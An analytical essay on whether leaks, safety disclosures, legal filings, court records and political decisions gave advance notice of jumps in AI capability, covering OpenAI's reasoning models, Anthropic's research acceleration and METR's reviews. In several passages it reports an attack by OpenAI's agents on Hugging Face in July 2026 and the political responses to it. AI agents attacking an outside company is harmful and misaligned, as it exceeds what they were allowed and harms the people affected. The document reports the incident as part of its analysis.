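- March 2022: Researchers at Stanford and Google introduced STaR, in which a model writes out its reasoning and then trains on the reasoning that led to correct answers.
- May 2023: OpenAI published *Let's Verify Step by Step*, which trained a second model to check each step of a solution. Using it to choose among many attempts solved 78% of a sample of competition mathematics problems.
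- November 2023: Reuters reported on an OpenAI project called Q*, which could solve school-level mathematics problems and had excited some of the staff.
- July 2024: Reuters reported that OpenAI was working on better reasoning under the name Strawberry, with a method similar to STaR. It could not establish when a product might appear.
- Early August 2024: Researchers at Google DeepMind and Berkeley showed that a small model with more computing time per answer could beat a model 14 times as large on some problems.
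- Late August 2024: The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI might release Strawberry in the autumn.
- 10 September 2024: The Information reported that the release would come within two weeks. OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini two days later.

By the middle of 2023, a careful reader of the papers could have expected developers to train models on successful reasoning and let them use more computing power on each answer, but could not have predicted when. The Q* report came ten months before the release, so anyone who expected a new kind of model within six months would have counted it as a false alarm. The only useful information about timing came from leaks about OpenAI's plans, about two weeks before the release.

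None of these signs indicated how large the jump would be. It was probably equal to about six months of progress on Epoch's index. The August paper came closest, but its comparison with a larger model applied only to some problems, and the small model gained much less on the hardest ones. The Q* report could have led readers to expect too little, because it mentioned only school-level mathematics. On release day, OpenAI announced that its reasoning model had solved 83% of the problems in a qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad, compared with 13% for its earlier model GPT-4o.

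Topic forecasts would probably have added little. Papers on step-by-step reasoning multiplied after 2022, so a growth forecast might well have flagged the subject, but it would have kept flagging it for two years without showing when a jump would come. Link prediction would have helped even less, because there was no new link to predict after researchers had combined language models with reinforcement learning before 2020.

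This list was also made with hindsight and includes only signs that pointed to a known success. In the same months, press reports described another OpenAI model, code-named Orion, as the company's next major advance. OpenAI released it as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and it scored far below the company's smaller reasoning models on competition mathematics. Someone who expected a jump from leaks about a promising unreleased model would have been right about Strawberry but wrong about Orion.

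## Do legal filings and safety disclosures give advance notice?

The only useful clues to the timing of OpenAI's first reasoning models came from leaks. Developers also make official statements about unreleased models in safety documents, in regulatory filings and, less willingly, in court. These statements are easier to check than rumours, and a company can face legal consequences for a false one. But they help a forecaster only if they come before the change in capability.

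### OpenAI's threshold warnings

OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each danger it tracks. In the 2025 version, a model is High in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. One way for a model to be Critical in cybersecurity is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI gave three prominent warnings between June 2025 and August 2026 that coming models might cross one of these thresholds:

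| Warning | Launch that followed | Days between |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June 2025: coming models expected to reach High in biology | ChatGPT agent, 17 July 2025 | 29 |
| 10 December 2025: coming models might reach High in cybersecurity | GPT-5.3-Codex, 5 February 2026 | 57 |
| 7 August 2026: OpenAI "cannot rule out" Critical in cybersecurity | GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026 | 27 |

A month or two of warning is useful to people who have to fix security holes. However, these lead times only measure how long before a launch the warning came. OpenAI had already built the model it described in August, and it chose the release date. If it had waited until Christmas, the lead time would have been much longer, but the warning would have been no more useful for predicting capability.

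For the first two launches, OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence of dangerous ability and was applying the High safeguards as a precaution. These launches therefore confirm OpenAI's decision to apply the safeguards but don't show a jump in capability.

Less prominent warnings came earlier. In February 2025, in the safety document for its deep research tool, OpenAI wrote that its models were on the cusp of the High threshold in biology. That was 142 days before ChatGPT agent. In November 2025 it wrote that it expected models to reach High in cybersecurity soon, 78 days before GPT-5.3-Codex. Both times, OpenAI released at least one major model in between that it judged to be below the threshold: o3 in April 2025 and GPT-5.2 in December. A forecaster who expected the very next model to cross would have recorded two false alarms. (Anthropic gave a similar hint in February 2025, 87 days before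 it launched Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections.)

The December warning also came after a jump in the relevant test scores. OpenAI reported that its models' success rate on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system, had risen from 27% in August to 76% in November. Anyone following those scores would have learned more, and sooner, than they would have from the warning.

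A threshold warning concerns one kind of ability, so a model can cross a threshold without being far ahead overall. The best score on Epoch's index was about 136 in September 2024. At the trend of 14 points a year, it would have reached about 164 by September 2026. Lee's article gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 166, about two months ahead of that trend. The scores come from different editions of the index, so this small lead may not be real.

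Neither of the two releases that may have been jumps in general capability seems to have had a warning of this kind. OpenAI published its safety document for o1-preview on the day it released the model, and rated the overall risk only "medium". Anthropic's last risk report before Claude Mythos Preview covered only Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models.

OpenAI launched a model with stricter safeguards soon after each of the three warnings, but none was clearly followed by a jump in general capability. Three cases are too few to estimate a likelihood ratio, and OpenAI itself issues the warnings, judges whether a model meets the threshold, and picks the launch date.

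### Anthropic's reassurances and METR's reviews

Safety disclosures can also lead forecasters to expect too little. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Its models had by then saturated most of its tests of autonomous work, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

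METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* lists many problems with the survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to its tools. The lowest possible answer was "unlikely", which meant anything below 50%. If all 16 had put the chance at 40%, they would all have given the most reassuring answer.

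Five of them at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted these five, but not the people who had given the reassuring answer, and concluded that the five had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more doubtful. One of the five never answered the question directly, and Anthropic counted that person as a no. METR saw no sign of strong pressure on the five, but thought that following up on only the worrying answers could bias the result.

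The question was also weak as a forecast because it was about what Opus 4.6 might do with better tools. Even perfect answers would have provided no information about Anthropic's next model, Claude Mythos Preview, which arrived about two months later.

In its summary, METR writes that it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of what had happened since, including months of public use without any credible report that Opus 4.6 had automated an important field. That is good evidence about Opus 4.6, but it can't give advance notice because it only becomes available after a release.

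METR also objected that Anthropic had ruled out the wrong event, full automation of research. Progress could still speed up enormously if AI wrote all the code, ran all the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction of the research. METR later estimated that Anthropic's acceleration had begun about four months before the risk report, with AI mostly assisting researchers, which supports the objection.

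The review was too slow to be a warning itself. METR began on 6 March and delivered its final versions on 27 April, 20 days after Mythos Preview came out. The review did not cover that model. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but did not use it, and it did not remove anything.

### Less than two

The main claim in Anthropic's next risk report, in August, was that AI had made the company's research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR, which had seen a private version, later wrote that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted by KSL.

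"Less than 2" fits the 1.97 that METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures, but it also fits 1.1, which would lead to a very different forecast. Progress at 1.1 times the old rate adds about five weeks' worth of progress per year, while 1.97 times the old rate adds almost a year's worth.

Outsiders learned the size of the acceleration in stages:

| Disclosure | Estimated pace, compared with the old rate |
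|---|---|
| Anthropic's August risk report, covering models up to 15 July | Less than 2 times |
| Claude Opus 5.5 system card, 22 September | At least 1.5 times |
| Haiku 5.5 system card, by early November | About 1.7 times |
| METR's report, 5 November | 1.9 times |

A system card is the technical and safety document that accompanies a model. Zvi Mowshowitz gives the figures for the two cards. A reader who combined the August and September disclosures would have had a rough range of 1.5 to 2, which contains METR's central estimate. Combining them takes some guesswork because they covered different models.

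Anthropic never clearly crossed its threshold without saying so. METR thought the July models might have crossed it. But according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article with a bot as co-author, METR added that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. Ajeya Cotra of METR read the November findings and thought Anthropic had crossed the threshold by then.

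Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes since the previous report, so a forecaster can't directly compare the February and August statements.

### What Anthropic told investors

Before a company sells shares to the public in the United States, it must file a registration statement, called an S-1, that describes the main risks to its business. Investors can sue over misleading statements in it, so the company has a reason to disclose bad news, but also to list every risk its lawyers can think of. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz finds that much of Anthropic's filing is boilerplate.

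Changes between versions are therefore more informative than the risks themselves. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* describes a warning in the first public version that Anthropic's use of AI in its own research might improve its models faster than its safety work could keep up. Zinner compares that version with the two that followed:

- On 26 October, Anthropic wrote that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened.
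- On 2 November, it added that this had already occurred in the past. It also wrote that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for a doubled pace.
- On 10 November, it wrote that it had met the threshold, and removed a line saying that none of its current models exceeded it.

Under Anthropic's policy, a doubled pace of progress meets the threshold only if it is double both the pace Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. It must also be plausible that automation caused a substantial part of the doubling, and likely that the trend would lead to even faster progress. A single model that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost would also meet the threshold, but Anthropic does not think it is close to that.

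The policy lets Anthropic declare a doubling that it expects but has not yet observed, and Anthropic did so in a November filing. The filing is an unusual disclosure because it is partly a forecast. The day before, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think that model met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the filing was about future models.

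Nobody can score the forecast because, as Zinner notes, Anthropic did not specify which models it meant, how much acceleration it expected, or when. METR had seen forecasts for future models, but Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from sharing them. The declaration also came five days after METR's report, so readers already knew that the pace had roughly doubled.

The threshold was also easy to miss. Most readers opened the 10 November amendment to find the share price, which Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) covers. Zinner found no separate announcement of it on Anthropic's website.

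Secrecy rules for share offerings caused a longer delay. Anthropic submitted a draft confidentially on 1 June, 147 days before the public could read any version. US regulators normally require companies to publish their earlier drafts before marketing the shares, so forecasters can then check whether the June draft already contained the warning about accelerating research. Once a company is listed, it also has to report material changes in its risks every quarter, which would give forecasters a regular series to compare, at least for changes the company considers material.

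### What the law makes developers report

Companies write their own safety policies and can change them. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, less than three years after the first version. Companies can't change laws as easily, and several laws require developers to report on powerful models. Most of these laws use training compute, the total number of calculations involved in training, to determine which models they cover.

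| Rule | Which models or developers | Who hears, and when | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Models trained with more than 10^25 operations | The European Commission, within two weeks of the developer reaching the limit or knowing that it will | A list of the models, without confidential details |
| US Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations | The federal government, on an ongoing basis | No required publication |
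| California's SB 53 | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million | The state's Office of Emergency Services: risks from internal use about every three months, critical safety incidents within 15 days | A safety framework, and a report on each new model by the day of release |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | State officials, within 72 hours of a safety incident | A safety framework |

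The EU rule gives the most advance notice of any in force. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a training run will pass 10^25 operations, and they often know this before the run starts because large runs have to be planned in advance. If training and testing take six months, the Commission could hear about a model more than five months before its release. The public gets no such notice, because the law sets no deadline for adding a model to the published list.

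The US order, which President Biden signed in October 2023, might have given the government similar notice. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports that would include any qualifying training run planned for the next six months. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department finalized the rule.

California's law, which has applied since January 2026, comes closest to addressing the problem at Anthropic, where the most capable models were internal. A large developer must regularly send the state a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using its own models internally. But catastrophic risk roughly means a risk that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars of damage. A company could double its rate of progress without concluding that this risk had changed much.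 The summaries are also exempt from the state's public records law, so journalists can't request them.

The duties in New York's law begin in January 2027, so the law has no track record yet. Its 72-hour deadline for incident reports is short, but those reports describe something that has already gone wrong.

The EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025 to help developers comply with the AI Act, goes further than any of these laws. Companies that sign its safety chapter, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did, agree to estimate when they will have a model in a higher tier of risk than any they have built. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain their assumptions. These estimates are highly relevant to forecasting, but they go to the EU's AI Office, and the public may see only a summary of each company's framework, with sensitive details removed.

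### Why a compute limit can miss a break

A compute limit catches models that are expensive to train, which are not always the ones that beat the trend. A rough formula for a model's strength is:

effective compute = operations used in training × efficiency of the method

Suppose a developer trains a model with 5 × 10^24 operations, half the EU limit. If a new method makes each operation four times as useful, the model is as strong as an older one that took 2 × 10^25 operations and required a notification. The new model does not require one, even though a forecaster would want to know about the method.

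Computing power used after training doesn't count either. A developer could raise a model's scores by letting it use more computing power on each answer, as OpenAI did with its first reasoning models, without adding to the model's training total.

Almost all the leading developers' models are above the limit of 10^25 training operations. Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above it by the middle of 2025. If nearly every leading model triggers a notification, whether or not it is ahead of the trend, the notification has a likelihood ratio of about 1.

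Regulators who see how many operations were used to train a model can forecast better than those who only learn that it passed the limit. If Toby Ord is right that an unusually large training run explains much of Claude Mythos's lead, the size of that run would have been a useful signal. But according to METR, an official watching Anthropic's total compute during the acceleration would have seen it grow at about the usual pace.

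### What court cases have revealed

Lawsuits can reveal documents that no company would choose to publish. Before a trial, each side can demand relevant emails and files from the other, and some of these become public as exhibits, though this usually takes years.

In *Musk v. OpenAI*, Elon Musk accuses the company he helped to found of abandoning its charitable purpose. In November 2024 his lawyers filed emails that OpenAI's founders had exchanged between 2015 and 2018, so the public read them six to nine years after they were written. OpenAI had already published some emails in its own defence that March, including one from December 2018 in which Musk wrote that the organisation would need billions of dollars a year. In 2018 this would have been a strong hint that running a leading AI developer was about to become extremely expensive, but by March 2024 that was common knowledge.

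Musk's first complaint, from February 2024, described Q*, an unreleased project that led towards OpenAI's reasoning models. This was more than six months before o1-preview came out. But Reuters had reported on Q* three months before the complaint, and Musk's lawyers added no technical evidence. A forecaster who treated the lawsuit as a separate signal from the news report would have counted the same rumour twice.

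Copyright cases have revealed a lot about training data:

- In a case brought by authors, documents unsealed in 2024 showed that OpenAI had deleted two large collections of books used to train GPT-3, a model from 2020.
- A judge's ruling in June 2025 described how Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated books, starting in 2021, and later bought and scanned millions of printed ones.
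- In *Kadrey v. Meta*, messages unsealed in January 2025 showed that in October 2023 a Meta executive had made GPT-4 the target for the company's next model. Meta had released that model, Llama 3, in April 2024.

Of these examples, the Meta messages come closest to a forecast, but they became public 15 months after the executive wrote them and nine months after the release of the model they discussed.

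A more recent document, obtained from OpenAI in the US government's antitrust case against Google, was the company's plan for ChatGPT in the first half of 2025. It described turning ChatGPT into a "super-assistant", now that OpenAI's reasoning models could reliably carry out tasks. Reporters found the plan among the exhibits in May 2025, about seven weeks before OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent. But OpenAI had already released Operator, which could use a web browser by itself, in January, so the plan confirmed a direction that was already public. It did not indicate how capable the next product would be.

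None of these cases gave the public advance notice of a jump in capability. This is unsurprising because most lawsuits are about something a company has already done, and judges often keep technical documents sealed if they still have commercial value. Those that become public easily tend to no longer matter to competitors. They are more useful to historians of AI, or to forecasters checking how well insiders predicted their own progress.

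### Proposals for earlier notice

Companies usually publish test scores when they release a model, so the public learns nothing about a better model that stays inside the company. In *Beyond benchmarks*, Mogensen and Stockton describe Ajeya Cotra's proposal that developers publish their highest internal scores on a fixed schedule, such as every three months.

Anthropic's case gives a rough idea of how much this would help. The first of the three unreleased models that METR examined finished training in July 2026. With quarterly publication, its scores should have been public by the end of September, a modest five weeks before METR's report. The larger benefit would be that anyone could test the trend with their own baseline, without waiting for a company to invite an evaluator. Companies could still choose flattering tests or delay an evaluation until just after a deadline, so the schedule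 would work best with a fixed set of tests.

Test scores also lag, because better research has to produce a better model before anyone can test it. Measuring how much of the research AI is doing might give earlier notice. Cotra would like to know what share of a company's code changes AI has both mostly written and mostly reviewed. Companies more often boast about the share of code that AI writes, which doesn't show whether a person still checks it all.

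Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 such measures. Four seem especially relevant to an acceleration:

- Compute efficiency: how much less computing power a developer needs each year to reach the same score. Large, sustained gains would suggest faster research, though they would not show whether AI was the cause.
- The division of computing power. If AI is doing more of the research, a growing share should go to running models inside the company.
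- Spending on computing power as a share of all research spending. It should rise as companies rely less on staff.
- Permission lists, which record what AI systems may do without a person's approval.

Some obvious measures of whether a company is automating its research, such as staff numbers, could be misleading. Chan and colleagues point out that people could become more valuable until AI can do nearly everything. The number of researchers might even rise until shortly before it fell.

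Staff surveys are cheap but subjective, though repeating the same question may make them more informative. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's employees estimated a 12-fold productivity gain in October, double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Even if both figures are too high, the doubling might reflect a real increase if the two polls were similar and the same sort of people answered both.

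These measures might change months before test scores do, since a company changes how it does research before it produces the resulting models. This is still a guess, because nobody has a long public series of these measures to compare with later jumps in capability. Their likelihood ratios and false-alarm rates are therefore unknown.

Companies also have reasons to withhold information. Chan and colleagues rate test scores, which companies already publish, among the least sensitive measures. They rate information about AI's role in major decisions, such as whether to launch a training run, among the most sensitive, because it could reveal a company's strategy. They suggest that governments collect some of the sensitive measures confidentially and perhaps publish only industry totals.

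Cotra doubts that totals would hide much, because there are so few leading companies that people could guess each one's numbers. She is also sceptical of leaving the evidence with a government agency. A small agency without enough technical staff might not interpret it in time, or might fail to convince others when it raised an alarm. She compares this to a pandemic in which only the government could see infection data. Her argument applies quite well to California, where an office that mainly prepares for disasters such as earthquakes and wildfires now receives summaries of the risks from unreleased models.

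Anthropic's worry about helping other developers speed up is a better reason to keep methods secret than to keep scores secret. But a score alone would still show rivals how far behind they were, and they might speed up in response.

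## Do political decisions come before jumps or after them?

Court documents can stay sealed for years, but most political decisions become public within days. Political decisions might therefore give earlier signals than court documents, unless the decisions only react to what is already public.

### Reactions to what everyone had seen

Several well-known political responses to AI came months after the events that seem to have prompted them:

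| Event | Response | Days later |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 | US Senate hearing with OpenAI's chief executive, 16 May 2023 | 167 |
| ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 | Executive Order 14110, 30 October 2023 | 334 |
| First reasoning models, 12 September 2024 | Early update of the International AI Safety Report, October 2025 | about 400 |
| Attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face, 11–13 July 2026 | US–China channel for AI incidents, 25 September 2026 | 74 |
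| The same attack | White House accord with six technology companies, 29 September 2026 | 78 |

ChatGPT clearly influenced the Senate hearing. Senator Richard Blumenthal opened it by playing remarks written by ChatGPT and spoken by an AI copy of his voice. But ChatGPT may have been more of a jump in public attention than in capability, since OpenAI built it on a model from a series that had finished training early in 2022. Epoch AI's public index doesn't score models from before 2023, so we can't use it to check this. When President Biden signed the executive order, GPT-4 had led the index for more than seven months, and no model overtook it for another four, so the order was a poor sign of imminent progress.

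The response to reasoning models was slower still. The International AI Safety Report is a yearly assessment for policymakers, backed by 30 countries. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explain why they updated it early in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. When the first edition came out in January 2025, reasoning models were new and their implications uncertain. By October, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from over 100 fields, had risen from about 5% to 25%, largely without bigger training runs. Bengio and colleagues inferred that developers would probably find more such techniques and that progress was unlikely to level off.

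The October 2025 update also described progress as quick and steady. METR later dated the start of Anthropic's acceleration to that same month. Nobody outside the company could have known this then. The update was right that progress would continue, but a reader would have expected it to continue at roughly the same pace.

The link between the agents' attack and the two responses of September 2026 is inferred from their timing and subject. The accord is a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside auditors, which are reasonable to want after such an attack. Governments may have become quicker to respond since 2023, but the faster response could also be because a voluntary agreement takes less time to arrange than a long executive order, and because officials can notice an attack more easily than a change in a trend.

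### Did chip controls make DeepSeek more efficient?

A political decision can also help to cause a jump. On 7 October 2022 the US government restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's o1 on several tests. DeepSeek had trained R1's base model, V3, with about 2.8 million GPU hours, which it valued at $5.6 million. Many commentators concluded that the controls had forced DeepSeek to become more efficient.

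DeepSeek's engineers provide some evidence that the 2022 US export rules affected how they trained V3. They used Nvidia's H800, a version of its H100 chip that complied with the rules. In a 2025 paper on the hardware, they explain that Nvidia had cut the speed of the links between chips from 900 to 400 gigabytes a second. They therefore avoided a common way of splitting each calculation across several chips that needs fast links. They also arranged the work so that chips could keep calculating while data moved between them.

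DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a July 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. He also estimated that Chinese developers needed about four times as much computing power as the best foreign ones to get the same result, because their methods were weaker and they used data less efficiently. If he was right, almost two years of chip controls had not yet made Chinese developers unusually efficient.

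There are also good reasons to doubt that the controls explain much of DeepSeek's efficiency:

- DeepSeek's parent company, the investment fund High-Flyer, had built a cluster of about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips before the controls. Its engineers chose a cheaper version of the chip and reported that this cut the cost of the system by half, so they were already economising.
- Nvidia could sell the H800 to China legally until the US government tightened the rules in October 2023. For the first year, the controls made DeepSeek's chips worse in one respect without cutting off the supply.
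- Other developers were becoming more efficient too. A 2024 study by Epoch AI and others estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. Over the 27 months between the controls and R1, that alone would cut the requirement about tenfold. The study's range of 5 to 14 months gives anything from 4 to 42 times.
- The $5.6 million covers only the final training run. DeepSeek stated that it excluded earlier research and experiments.

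Epoch AI's table of models allows a rough comparison between DeepSeek and OpenAI, an American company that could buy any chip it wanted. DeepSeek's May 2025 version of R1 took about 4.0 × 10^24 operations to train and scored 142.0 on the index. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released ten weeks later, took 4.9 × 10^24 and scored 140.6. The two models reached similar scores with similar computing power, but OpenAI could have learned from the methods DeepSeek had published and from its own larger models.

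The controls probably influenced how DeepSeek's engineers moved data between chips. It is unknown whether they made V3 much cheaper overall, because nobody can observe what DeepSeek would have spent with unlimited H100s. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in January 2025 that V3's cost was roughly in line with the existing trend. He was also arguing for stricter controls, but the eight-month estimate is broadly consistent with his claim about V3.

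R1 was not a jump in the best available capability either. OpenAI's o1 took the lead on Epoch's index on 17 December 2024 and kept it for 98 days, through R1's release. DeepSeek later seems to have fallen further behind. Its May 2025 model scored lower than o1 had five months earlier, and its V4 Pro scored 149.7 in April 2026, which GPT-5 had passed more than eight months earlier. A shortage of chips could explain this, but each score is uncertain by several points, and two comparisons are too few to establish a trend.

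A forecaster in October 2022 could reasonably have expected the controls to slow Chinese developers and push them towards cheaper methods. That expectation would have been little help in predicting when R1 would be released, which was more than two years later.

### Did insiders reveal the acceleration?

The calls for restraint in the summer of 2026 are more promising signals, because many of the people behind them could see unreleased models. On 28 July, employees of the leading developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short open letter to the US government. The letter lists 1,171 signatories, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

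The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI research, in case the world needed them. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Shivam also stresses this distinction in *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*. It matters for forecasting because someone can want these tools developed without thinking that AI progress has sped up.

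The letter describes rapid acceleration as a risk, not as something already under way. A few signatories went further in their personal comments. Dawn Song, a vice-president at Meta, wrote that the pace of progress was itself accelerating. Matthew Rahtz, who had spent three years evaluating AI at Google, called the recent pace a shock. Stephanie Chan, also at Google, wrote that she had been surprised every few months for the last few years. Surprise that frequent would have occurred in both slow and fast periods, so it is a poor signal of a change in pace.

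Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that many employees expected automated research to accelerate soon, which seems a fair reading. But METR estimated that Anthropic's models had already been improving faster for more than nine months.

Amodei was more direct on 12 September, when he called for slower improvement in AI's capabilities in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). His first reason was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. His second was the attack on Hugging Face, which he feared a more capable group of agents could repeat on a much larger scale.

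His first reason is a technical disclosure in a political essay. It came 54 days before METR's report and ten days before Anthropic published its estimate of at least 1.5 times the old rate. Anyone who believed him would have learned of the acceleration somewhat early, but not its size, because "drastically" could mean almost any number. His date is also about eight months later than METR's. The two dates may be compatible if AI's contribution was small at first, since The Indian Express reports that METR found it grew over time.

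Amodei said the process was beginning "across the industry", but the later evidence for this is mixed. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI published research in November that found only a small increase in its models' rate of progress, using a measure similar to METR's. A forecaster who applied Amodei's warning to every developer would probably have overestimated OpenAI's progress.

### Other reasons to call for restraint

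The attack on Hugging Face might have prompted both the letter and the essay, even without any acceleration. Metz and Ghaffary note in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that the letter appeared days after OpenAI disclosed the attack. But they report that Anthropic had said in June, before the attack, that the world should have the option to slow or pause AI development. The letter itself doesn't mention the attack. So the attack probably explains some of the timing and support better than it explains the original idea.

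Amodei had other possible motives. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, notes that an Anthropic researcher's recent resignation had drawn public attention to AI safety, and that some people saw the essay as marketing before the company's share offering. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic was already leading the race it wanted to slow. A leading company could gain from a slower race whether or not progress had sped up.

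An invented example shows how much these explanations weaken the signal. Suppose that after an attack like the one in July, employees would publish such a letter 60% of the time if progress had accelerated and 40% of the time if it had not. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so the letter would raise a 10% chance of acceleration to 14%. Without an attack, the figures might be 30% and 5%, and the same letter would raise the chance to 40%.

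Forecasters can also misread political refusals. According to Alberto, President Trump rejected a proposed slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and Chinese state media called the proposal an attempt to hold China back. Both responses were about competition between countries, and anyone who took them as evidence that AI was progressing normally would have been wrong, at least about Anthropic.

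Amodei's essay may be more useful for what it leads developers to disclose. It committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators lasting access, and Mother Jones reports that the company has promised such access to six METR staff. If they can publish what they find, the next acceleration might take less than thirteen months to confirm. (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, followed in November with proposed principles for legislation.)

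### How often would a record follow anyway?

The employees' letter came 37 days before OpenAI launched the record-breaking GPT-6 Astra. Amodei's essay and the White House accord came 58 and 41 days, respectively, before the next record, set by Claude Fable 5.2. Records occur often enough that this timing is not striking.

Epoch AI finds that 17 models took the lead on its index from 29 February 2024 through June 2026, or one about every 50 days. If these changes fell at random, the chance of at least one in any 60-day period would be:

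1 − e^(−60 ÷ 50) ≈ 70%

The actual share was even higher, at about 87% of dates, because the records were more evenly spaced than random events. Four leads lasted longer than 60 days, at 98, 96, 84 and 61 days. The only dates without a new record in the next 60 days were the first 38, 36, 24 and 1 days of those leads, respectively, or 99 of the 784 days between the first change and the last. This calculation uses Epoch AI's dates but is not Epoch AI's own. Even if five announcements were unrelated to the records, there would be about a 50% chance that a record followed every one of them within 60 days.

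The same share of dates came within 60 days after a record, so a forecaster can't use timing alone to show that politicians were reacting to a new model, either. The hearing and the safety report are better evidence because the people involved made the connection themselves.

Many of these records were also set by tiny margins. Epoch AI counts any increase as a change of leader, even when it is well within the uncertainty of the scores. A decision is less likely to come shortly before a jump by luck than shortly before a new record. Only two releases in those 28 months may have been jumps, the first reasoning models and Claude Mythos Preview, so a random date had about a 14% chance of falling in the 60 days before one. But two cases are too few to show whether political decisions precede jumps more often than random dates do.

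Earlier public calls for caution give a rough idea of the false alarms:

| Call | Days until a new record | Nearest estimated acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter for a six-month pause, 22 March 2023 | 344 | Began about a year later |
| Statement on the risk of extinction, 30 May 2023 | 275 | Began ten or eleven months later |
| Statement against building superintelligence, 22 October 2025 | 27 at most | Began that month |
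| Employees' letter, 28 July 2026 | 37 at most | Began more than nine months earlier |
| Amodei's essay, 12 September 2026 | 58 | Began about eleven months earlier |

With a limit of six months, both calls from 2023 were false alarms. They came during GPT-4's 352-day lead, the longest in Epoch AI's data. One might discount the pause letter because, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* notes, Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman did not sign it. But both signed the statement on extinction two months later, so a warning from people with inside knowledge can also come well before anything happens. (That statement was about the danger of AI in general, not its current pace.)

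The October 2025 statement has the best timing of the five but was probably based on the least inside information. None of the heads of the leading developers signed it, and its supporters wanted a ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) regardless of how fast AI was progressing. It was almost certainly a coincidence that the statement came so close to the start of Anthropic's acceleration.

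### Do delayed releases make later jumps larger?

A political decision or a safety concern can lead a company to delay a model. Whether its next release is a larger jump depends on what the company does during the delay.

If a company finishes a model and releases it unchanged after a delay, the jump is smaller, because each month of waiting takes a month off the model's lead over the trend. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, after months of safety work. The same model would have been about seven months further ahead of the trend in August.

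The company may instead skip a release and bring out a better model later. Suppose its internal models improve by 14 points a year and it normally releases one every three months, so each is 3.5 points better than the last. If it skips a release, the next one is 7 points better than the last one released. This larger increase isn't a jump, because the old trend would have reached the same score after six months.

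The replacement can still look like a jump because the public record stays flat during the gap before it. A forecaster who includes those flat months will underestimate the past rate. In this example, when the replacement was due, the public score would have risen by only 7 points in nine months, or 9.3 points a year. At that rate, a 7-point step should take nine months, but only six have passed since the last release. The forecaster would report a jump of three months even though the company's rate of progress had not changed.

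Claude Mythos Preview is the closest real case. Bogaart and colleagues report that Anthropic's partners were using it to find and fix software bugs before its public release. Epoch AI's table lists an early version but gives it no score. On 28 May 2026, Anthropic's best public model in the table was Claude Opus 4.8, at 158.3. Twelve days later, Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, a gain that would take about ten weeks at the industry's usual pace.

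Some of that gain may have come from work that Anthropic had held back since April, but this is an inference, and the uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap widely. More importantly, the gain did not raise the highest public score, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had already scored 161.3 in April. When one company holds back work, its rivals usually keep the public trend going.

A pause in training is different because it stops some of the progress itself. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI paused training for just over two weeks before releasing GPT-6 Astra to a limited group. At 14 points a year, a two-week pause would lose about half a point. The uncertainty range for a single model in Epoch AI's table is often more than ten points wide, so the index is too imprecise to detect the effect of such a short pause or of any catching up afterwards.

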